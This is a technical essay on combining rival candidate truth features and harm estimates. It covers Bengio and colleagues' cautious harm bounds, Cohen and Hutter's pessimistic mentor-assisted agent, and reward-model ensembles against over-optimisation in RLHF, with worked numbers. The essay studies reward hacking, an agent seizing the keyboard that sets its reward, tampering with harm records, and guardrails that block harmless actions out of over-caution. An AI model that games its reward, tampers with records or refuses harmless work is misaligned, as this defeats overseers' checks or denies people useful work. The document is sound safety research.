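Let $W$ be 1 divided by the true candidate's weight. If the true candidate's probabilities are correct, $W$ doesn't rise on average when a new label arrives. Suppose the true candidate and one rival start with weight 0.5 each, so $W$ is 2. The true candidate gives a claim probability 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.5. With probability 0.8 the claim is true and $W$ falls to 1.625, and with probability 0.2 it is false and $W$ rises to 3.5. The average is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, which is its starting value.

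A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. So if the true candidate starts with weight 0.2, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never drops below 0.01, however many labels arrive. In general, if the true candidate has prior weight $\pi^*$ and the acceptable chance of failure is $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its weight never falls below $\delta\pi^*$ (Proposition 4.2).

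The simplest bound that follows from this is Proposition 4.3. If $w_i$ is candidate $i$'s current weight and $h_i$ its probability of harm, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$h^* \;\le\; \max_i \frac{w_i\, h_i}{\delta\, \pi^*}$$

where $h^*$ is the true candidate's probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues call this bound weak, and the patch shows why. The largest product is C's 0.16. With $\pi^*$ at 0.2 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the bound is 0.16 ÷ 0.01 = 16, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To bring it down to 10%, no candidate's product could exceed 0.001.

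Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 do better by using the weights only to decide which candidates to admit. List the candidates from heaviest to lightest. The $n$th candidate belongs to the admitted set, which we can call the α-set, if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight down to that point:

$$w_n \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m$$

The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm in this set. A always belongs, because it comes first. B belongs if $\alpha$ is at most 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and C belongs if $\alpha$ is at most 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2. At an $\alpha$ of 0.2, all three stay and the cautious probability that the patch is safe is 0.20. At 0.3, C drops out and the cautious probability rises to 0.90, even though there is no new evidence about the patch.

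By Proposition 4.4, if $\alpha < \delta\pi^*$, where $\pi^*$ is the true candidate's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true candidate is always in the set. Proposition 4.5 follows because the highest harm probability in a set that contains the true candidate is at least the true harm probability. If C is the true candidate, with a prior weight of 0.2, and we accept a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01. Proposition 4.4 gives no guarantee when $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.3.

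This requirement may be stricter than necessary. If the candidates have given the same probabilities to every trusted label, the weights haven't changed, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 is enough to keep C. The lower value protects against a run of labels that happen to count against the true candidate.

The guarantee is quite strong when its conditions hold. The 5% is the chance that the bound ever fails, not the share of questions on which it fails. The guarantee also covers every action anyone might ask about, including actions chosen because they look safe. But it assumes exact weights. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the weights with a neural network, and they list as an open problem how to stop an AI system from finding loopholes in the approximation.

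### How small must α be?

The condition on $\alpha$ depends on the true candidate's prior weight, which nobody knows, so someone has to choose the smallest prior weight that the guarantee should cover. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in the true candidate's description halves the largest $\alpha$ that the guarantee allows. If singling out the truth takes 20 bits, as Roger estimated for CCS directions, there are about a million candidates. With equal prior weights and a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 1 in 20 million.

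The α-set is always finite, even if the list of candidates is infinite. Each admitted candidate after the first multiplies the running total by at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the total can't exceed 1. If the heaviest candidate has weight 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the total can at most double, so the set has at most 69 candidates, any of which could determine the answer.

Duplicates can push a candidate out of the cautious estimate, which is a different problem from the one they cause in an average. Adding copies of C doesn't itself change a maximum, but if ten copies share C's weight, as the remedy for averages requires, each has only 0.02. The first copy then has 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%, of the running total. At an $\alpha$ of 0.2, all ten drop out and the cautious probability of safety rises from 0.20 to 0.90. It would be safer to merge the copies into one candidate before testing which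 candidates belong.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a small simulation of a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the 10 arms was described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent could see. A hidden list of the same length determined the average payout of every arm, so there were 1,024 theories about the payouts, all equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The arms with the best payouts were therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

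Each episode lasted up to 25 steps. At each step, a guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a threshold, and the agent chose among the rest, favouring arms with higher expected payouts. If the guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails. One used Proposition 3.3, others used Proposition 4.5 with different values of $\alpha$, and another used the average over all theories, which is the linear pool with Bayesian weights. For comparison, a "cheating" guardrail used the true theory.

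With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, sometimes the reverse. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as restrictive as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with low $\alpha$.

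This is weak support for the cautious rule. Each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The proposition guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, and the middling values were presumably above that. So the settings that performed reasonably probably lacked the guarantee, while those with the guarantee are at the end of the range where the guardrail blocked nearly everything.

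A further test measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened more often than the theory requires, but the overall rate was misleading because most of the overestimates came from safer arms, where they mattered less. For arms with a true explosion risk of 50%, guardrails with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

The cheating guardrail, which knows the true theory, still had a high death rate with a threshold of 0.1, because taking 25 steps with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Limiting the risk of each action does little to limit the total risk of a long series unless the threshold takes the length of the series into account.

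The simulation was also easier than the problem of rival truth features because the true theory was certain to be on the list and each payout gave the agent evidence about which theory was right. When nobody can check the claims, the agent gets no such evidence, so a guardrail that starts by rejecting almost everything will keep doing so.

### Harm and recorded harm

The paper includes a case that closely resembles the choice between truth and human opinion. One theory gives the probability that harm has occurred, and another gives the probability that someone has recorded harm as having occurred. They make the same predictions about everything else. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the theories, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

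The data consist of records, so a harm that goes unrecorded counts as evidence against the theory that predicted a real harm. If the recording process fails in this way, the theory about records starts to fit the data better. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect the true theory to come out ahead even if the records contain no mistakes.

The cautious rule is useful here because the true theory only has to stay in the set, even if it doesn't rank first. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably remain in the set until the first recording failure. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as a harm, the AI system could avoid the first instance of tampering, which would make later evidence unreliable.

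The same reasoning applies to a true candidate and a human imitator. In the earlier example, where the imitator's description was 5 bits shorter, the linear pool gave a false claim a probability of 0.92. If the harm comes from acting on a false claim, the cautious value is the true candidate's 0.10, as long as that candidate stays in the set. The true candidate's weight is 1/33, or about 0.03, so a guarantee that allows a 5% chance of failure requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.0015.

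Mistaken labels that favour the imitator weaken this protection. Two mistakes of the kind described earlier would cut the true candidate's weight to about 0.0003, and it would drop out of the set. The proposition assumes that the data come from the true theory, so this doesn't contradict it. But the labels that people consistently get wrong are exactly the ones that distinguish the truth from human opinion, and they all favour the imitator.

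Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a similar pair of theories about an agent's reward. In one, the reward is whatever number somebody types at a certain keyboard, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. An agent that averages the two might try seizing the keyboard to find out which is right, but an agent that acts on whichever theory predicts less reward would expect little from seizing it, since the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and add that, in the spirit of pessimism, reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

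None of this explains where the harm probabilities come from. In a forum post about the 2024 paper, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the writer accepts that obtaining them probably requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is getting a model to report what it knows instead of what people would believe. Candidate truth features are one attempt to solve ELK, so we can't use the bound to show that they work.

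### What caution costs

If no candidate is right, there is no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. Say the first gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Each toss shifts the odds between them by a factor of 9 towards the theory that favoured the result, and the weights never settle. Suppose heads is the harm and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Whenever tails are ahead by three or more, the first theory drops out of the set and the cautious estimate of the harm is 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5. More data doesn't help, because this happens infinitely often.

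The opposite failure is that one bad candidate can block everything. If C tracks a character who distrusts all software, no patch will ever pass, and at an $\alpha$ of 0.01 a candidate needs only 1% of the weight to have this effect. A more thorough search makes this failure more likely. If a search finds 20 irrelevant features, and each has an independent 5% chance of rating a good patch as dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks the patch is 64%.

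Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. They point out that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still count harmless actions as harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which planning for the worst possible outcome of every action did more harm than good.

Another drawback appears on questions beyond human knowledge, where, as Burns noted, a human-opinion feature should be near 50/50. Suppose an AI system has designed a compound that no human chemist can assess. The true candidate gives "this compound is safe" a probability of 0.99, and the human-opinion candidate gives it 0.50. The cautious value is 0.50, so the compound fails any reasonable safety threshold. If the true candidate had given it 0.01, the cautious value would have been 0.01. The rule therefore uses the model's superhuman knowledge only when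 that knowledge is of a danger.

This loss may be acceptable for a guardrail whose only job is to stop disasters, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to use the model's discoveries that people can't check. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts a related loss in his own design, which he says may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

"Most cautious" also has no meaning until someone names a harm. For the harm "we install an unsafe patch", the most cautious candidate is C, with an estimate of 0.80. But rejecting a safe patch is also a harm, because the patch may close a security hole that attackers already know about. For that harm, the most cautious candidate is A, with 0.95. Either choice is dangerous by some candidate's estimate, and the two highest estimates add up to 1.75. The bound is valid for each harm separately, but it doesn't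 determine which harm to risk.

### Asking a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest that over-caution might be manageable if the AI system had a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter had already worked out a version of this idea. Their agent tries to earn reward in a world it doesn't understand, and it assigns Bayesian weights to a countable list of world-models that includes the true one. It adds models to a set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, then chooses the plan whose worst expected reward across the set is highest. For the three patch candidates, a $\beta$ of 0.75 would include A and B, while a $\beta$ of 0.95 would include all three. This set handles duplicates better than the α-set does. If ten versions of C had a weight of 0.02 each, a $\beta$ of 0.95 would include eight of them.

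Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything new, so a mentor sometimes chooses its actions. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the mentor's expected reward in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case figure is zero for every plan.

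Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls towards zero. The agent does better than the mentor in one toy example, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 1/2. The agent comes to choose the higher-reward action more than half the time.

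Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Its proof uses the same ambiguity that makes rival truth features troublesome. For any event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the list of world-models includes an altered copy of the true model in which all reward stops forever once $E$ happens. Until then the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no amount of evidence can reduce its weight relative to the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses a different plan or lets the mentor decide. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

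$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the altered copy's prior weight. Nobody has to recognise or describe $E$ in advance, so this covers disasters that the designers didn't think of.

The guarantee also covers good events, because the agent avoids a new event for being new, whether it would be a catastrophe or a cure. The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is 0.01, keeping the chance of failure to 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9995, and an event that takes a long description could require a $\beta$ much closer to 1. The results on performance hold only in the limit, and computing the weights is intractable unless the list of models is very simple.

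For contested claims, the mentor would be a person who receives the claim when the system abstains. This person can choose something safe, such as leaving the old software running, without knowing whether the claim is true. But the agent learned to consult its mentor less often because it received rewards and could update its weights. If nobody ever finds out whether the answer was right, the person would have to keep handling the same kinds of cases.

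Later work has made the idea of a mentor more practical in some respects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a guarantee that an agent's average shortfall in reward goes to zero over time in large or infinite environments where some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy's earlier method required a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. The new method doesn't, but unlike the earlier one it needs a measure of how similar two situations are.

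*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the Bayesian approach and limits how often the agent needs the mentor's help. Over the first $T$ steps, the expected number of steps the mentor takes for exploration grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\log T$, so these steps make up a shrinking share of the total. The agent defers to the mentor for safety only a constant number of times. As with the earlier results, a central theorem depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

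### From the maximum back to an average

Bengio's research has since moved in another direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that can block another AI system's actions when their probability of harm is too high. This guardrail can favour the safest option if some interpretations of a proposed policy suggest harm, so it partly resembles the committee argument.

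The rule changed in 2026, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a formal case for this design, which Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail uses a single probability that already averages over the possibilities, instead of searching for the most cautious theory. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

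The difference from the 2024 rule can decide whether the patch is installed. Suppose the named harm has a 1% chance of happening without the patch. Installing it raises the log-odds of harm by 3.3 if the chance afterward is the linear pool's 0.215, and by 6.0 if it is C's 0.80. With a threshold of 4, the patch would be allowed under the average but blocked under C, the most cautious candidate. The 2026 design counts a dangerous interpretation only in proportion to its weight, which reduces over-caution but means a correct minority can again be outweighed.

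People must still specify the harm for this guardrail. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and don't try to resolve it. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe default, and say that settings where abstention is itself risky need a separate analysis. One example is when a security patch is urgently needed.

Their safety theorem covers a different danger from the 2024 bounds. It limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose use, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of the named harm too far. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The argument that their product is small relies on serious harm needing many coordinated errors. For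 example, a mental-health chatbot might cause severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be $10^{-20000}$, although the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Rival truth features are a difficult case for this reasoning because a predictor that had learned human opinion would underestimate every danger that people overlook, and those errors would line up without any coordination. The 2026 design tries to prevent this in the training data. It records ordinary text as "this source claimed X" and treats "X is true" as a separate, hidden variable, so that someone can ask about the fact instead of the opinion. That addresses the right problem, but the paper gives only requirements for this step, not a finished algorithm. It also acknowledges that ELK remains partly unsolved,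 because a model may hold beliefs in a form that it can't put into words.

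## What happens when answers are optimised against the combined score?

A candidate's mistakes matter more when someone uses its scores to choose between answers. If an AI system writes one patch and people then check it, the candidates may overrate or underrate it. If the system writes 500 patches and installs the one with the highest combined score, that patch is much more likely to be overrated, because a patch can reach the top either by being safe or by looking safer than it is.

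Suppose candidate A badly overrates 1 in 100 patches. Among 500 patches, the chance that it overrates at least one is 99.3%. Suppose also that A, B and C each give a typical patch a 0.70 probability of being safe, but for one flawed patch A gives 0.99 while B and C correctly give 0.50. With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the linear pool for the flawed patch is 0.745, so it ranks above the typical patches at 0.70. A system that ranked patches by their lowest probability would not choose the flawed patch, because its lowest is 0.50.

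The minimum fails only if all three candidates overrate the same patch. If each independently overrates 1 patch in 100, all three overrate the same patch 1 time in a million, and the chance of finding such a patch among 500 is about 0.05%. If they all overrate the same patches, the chance is 99.3% again and the minimum gives no protection.

Training can take this further than selection, because reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model towards answers that score well. The trained model can give answers that the original model would almost never have written, and nobody has tested the candidate features on such answers.

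### Ensembles of reward models

The closest experiments use reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write answers that get high scores. After a while, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse by people's standards, which is called over-optimisation and is a form of reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers become statistically less like those of the original model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

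In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether a group of reward models, called an ensemble, is harder to exploit than one. If $R_1, \dots, R_k$ are the scores that $k$ reward models give an answer, the three ways of combining them were

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad\quad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

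The mean is a linear pool with equal weights, and the worst-case score corresponds to acting on the most cautious candidate. The variance-penalised score lowers the mean when the models disagree, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. With the same weights as before, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 lowers the flawed patch's score from 0.745 to 0.715, so the patch would still win, while a $\lambda$ of 1 lowers it to 0.685, and the patch would lose.

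To measure over-optimisation without paying people to judge every answer, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a "gold" scorer that stood in for human judgment. They trained five much smaller reward models on the gold scorer's preferences between pairs of answers. The five models had the same training data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the gold scorer's preferences, because human raters disagree at least that often.

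The simpler test was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, here up to 12,500, and the highest-scoring one is selected. With the noisy labels, selecting by the mean led to over-optimisation, where choosing from more answers eventually lowered the gold score. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no such decline. Without the noise, none of the three rules over-optimised. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it.

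Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two conservative rules alone only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The language model trained on the mean seems to have moved towards answers that some reward models overrated, which supports the explanation in the patch example.

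The language model in these experiments had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the main results used reward models with 44 million. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), found that taking the minimum over three scoring layers on one shared network worked about as well as taking it over three separate networks. Sharing the network reduces the compute needed, but the result also suggests that the separate networks may not have added much useful diversity.

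### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Pretraining is the initial training on general text, and fine-tuning is the later training on preferences. For two of the three tasks, the preferences came from people instead of a gold scorer.

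On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But on the summary and dialogue tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Candidate truth features pose a very similar problem, because they agree on every check but disagree elsewhere.

Averaging helped, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n selection with the largest reward models (3 billion parameters), the chosen summaries beat the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose models differed in pretraining seed. The choice of combining rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, although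 the conservative rules did slightly better on summarisation when the reward models were smaller.

No rule for combining scores can detect a mistake that every reward model makes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Training on the ensemble had the same effects as training on its members. The researchers suggest that optimisation had moved the answers far from the training data, into a region where all the reward models made the same kind of error.

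Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this mathematically. In a simple version of their model, scorer $j$ gives an answer the score $q + c + u_j$, where $q$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error that all the scorers share and $u_j$ is that scorer's own error. If the errors are independent and there are $J$ scorers, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

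$$\text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean. Say the shared error has variance 1 and each scorer's own error has variance 4. Averaging five scorers cuts the error variance from 5 to 1.8, but even a thousand scorers can't bring it below 1. If we swap the two variances, the average of five scorers has an error variance of 4.2, while disagreement falls from 3.2 to 0.8. The ensemble now looks more trustworthy but is much less accurate.

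Afrin and Shihab prove that we can't determine the shared error from the scores alone. If we add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from its shared error, every score stays the same. Finding the shared error therefore requires outside evidence about quality. For truth features, that evidence would be trusted labels on the contested claims, which we don't have.

They also bound the effect of searching through many answers. If the mean's error has variance $v$ and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then the expected overestimate for the best-scoring of $K$ answers is at most

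$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

plus any constant error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. This grows slowly, so increasing $K$ from 100 to 12,500 raises the limit by only 43%. Reducing $v$ from 5 to 1.8 lowers it by 40%. The bound depends on the errors staying the same size during the search, which may not be true when training keeps producing stranger answers.

In their largest test of combining rules, five scorers each rated 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and a penalty on disagreement. These differences were well within the margin of error. A correct answer was available for 36.7% of the problems, so all the rules missed most of the possible improvement. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these results are a poor guide to stronger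 systems.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules approximate or are special cases of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest scores but pays a cost for moving away from the original weights. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \sum_i w_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}$$

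where $r_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\beta$ sets the cost of shifting weight. With a very large $\beta$, the adversary can hardly move and $\tilde r$ is the weighted mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest score.

For the original patch, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 gives 0.36, which lies between the linear pool's 0.785 and C's 0.20. C's weight still matters at this setting, since cutting it from 0.20 to 0.02 and giving the difference to A raises the result to about 0.59. This is a compromise between ignoring a minority of low probabilities and always adopting the lowest one, but somebody still has to choose $\beta$.

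The variance penalty approximates this formula, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. It is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but can be badly wrong if a few reward models disagree sharply with the rest. With $\beta = 0.05$, and therefore $\lambda = 10$, the exact formula gives 0.28 for the patch, while the variance penalty gives −0.08, which isn't a valid probability. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem with ten reward models, eight of which rate an answer highly while two flag it. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't establish which setting works best in practice.

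### Does pessimism still help?

The results since 2025 are mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, including the variance penalty with an ensemble of three reward models, on language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger scorer preferred to a reference answer.

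| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Variance-penalised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

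On the instruction-following task, training against one reward model made the answers worse than the starting model's. The ensemble prevented most or all of this damage but brought little or no improvement over the starting model. On summaries, where a single reward model worked fairly well, the ensemble did worse in all four cases. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ensemble because its members were smaller, to keep the total size similar. Several of its results also came from a single run. But larger reward models didn't help the ensemble on summaries with Pythia 1B, where it had done worst.

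Ono and colleagues argue that pessimism often fails because it doesn't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. In their training, a model writes several answers to a prompt, then becomes more likely to write those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others. A scoring error is harmful when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. Their method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move each answer to the other side, and reduces or reverses the influence of answers that a small change would move. It had the best result in five of the six settings, including 60.0% on summaries with Pythia 1B. It still needed a KL penalty, since answer quality collapsed when that penalty was very small.

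A different approach is to train one reward model to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for a reward model that still predicts people's choices well but gives the lowest possible scores, relative to a reference, to the answers that selection would favour. This is close to searching for the most cautious of all the candidates that fit the trusted labels, without listing them first.

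With no KL penalty, a language model trained on the pessimistic scores beat human-written summaries 40.8% of the time. Ordinary scores reached 7.2% without the penalty and 40.2% with it. On summaries, then, pessimism worked about as well as the usual KL penalty, although it did clearly better on a task of continuing film reviews positively. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic scores lowered their result to 36.0%, a sign of too much caution. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the reward models considered.

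Theoretical work still uses the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model. RLHF practitioners seem to have kept the KL penalty and little else. The RLHF textbook notes that many other restraints appeared in the literature, then disappeared in the next round of models.

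### How far the comparison carries

Most of these ensembles contain reward models that learned the same task and differ only by random seed, whereas candidate truth features may track different things. If one tracks truth and another tracks what people would say, optimising their average can favour false answers that people find convincing, because the second candidate gives them a high probability. The minimum should work better here than it did with reward models, because the candidate that tracks truth should not overrate the same falsehoods. This is only an argument, and it depends on one of the candidates tracking truth.

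A very cautious candidate can also remove the benefit of having several. Suppose C gives every patch between 0.10 and 0.30, while A and B never go below 0.50. The lowest probability is then always C's, so a system that maximises the minimum is optimising against C alone and will exploit C's mistakes. Reward models can have a similar problem, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change which answer it ranks highest. Eisenstein and colleagues had to adjust their training to keep scores comparable between models. Probabilities already share a scale, but one candidate can still be lower than the others on every claim.

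The linear pool's guarantee still holds under selection, which is an advantage over averages of reward scores. If the true candidate has a weight of 0.2 and a patch's pooled risk is 1%, the patch's risk under the true candidate is at most 5%, however many patches the system tried. But if the best patch has a pooled risk of 20%, its risk under the true candidate could be anything up to 100%.

The researchers in the reward-model experiments could also tell when optimisation had gone too far. Coste and colleagues used the gold scorer to choose the KL penalty for each rule in their main reinforcement-learning comparison, and Ono and colleagues used their stronger scorer to choose the settings for every method. Nobody has such a scorer for claims that people can't check. Someone optimising answers against candidate truth features would have to decide beforehand how cautious to be, and would see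 the combined score rise whether the answers were getting better or worse.

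## What does an interval report mean, and how is it built?

An interval report gives the lowest and highest probabilities among the candidates, whereas averaging them or acting on the most cautious one leaves a single number. For the software patch, the interval runs from C's 0.20 to A's 0.95.

Interval reports come from the theory of imprecise probability, which grew out of dissatisfaction with single numbers. Suppose we know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. Ordinary probability theory assigns heads 0.5 in both cases, although only the fair coin's figure rests on evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher James Joyce argues that this difference is worth representing. On his view, heads gets exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other. The philosopher Isaac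 Levi held that a clear-headed person may decline to give a number because the evidence would make any number "unwarranted and arbitrary", as quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

### Credal sets and lower and upper probability

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. We can picture it as a committee whose members each have a complete and consistent set of probabilities. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set, the lower and upper probabilities of a claim $X$ are

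$$\underline{P}(X) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X) \qquad\quad \overline{P}(X) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X)$$

For a finite list of candidates, the lower and upper probabilities of a claim are the minimum and maximum of the candidates' probabilities for it. The upper probability of a claim equals one minus the lower probability of its negation, so an upper probability of 0.95 for "safe" means a lower probability of 0.05 for "unsafe". Learning a fact means updating each probability function in the set by Bayes' rule, and the updated functions form the new set.

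The statistician Peter Walley, author of *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), explained the two numbers through bets. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. With an interval of 0.20 to 0.95, they would buy at 15 cents and sell at 97 cents, but at 50 cents they would do neither. Someone with a single probability would take at least one side of the bet at any price.

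Candidate truth features fit this definition only roughly. A probe scores one claim at a time, and its scores for a claim and its negation need not add up to one. Even a consistent candidate may not determine a single probability for a combination of claims. If A gives each of two patches a 0.95 chance of being safe, and nobody knows how their risks are related, the probability that both are safe could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95. If C gives each patch a 0.20 chance, the probability for both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

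### What 0.20 to 0.95 asserts

The interval runs from 0.20 to 0.95, the lowest and highest values the three candidates give the patch. It is not a confidence interval, though it is easily mistaken for one. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Taking the lowest and highest of three numbers has no such coverage rate, and on some topics the interval might never contain the right answer.

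Connecting the interval to the truth requires an extra assumption. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) builds credal sets from several neural networks and assumes that the process that generated the data lies inside the set. If it does, its probabilities lie between the ends of the interval. The same applies to the patch. If A, B or C is the true candidate, its probability is from 0.20 to 0.95. If none of them is, the interval might not contain a sensible figure.

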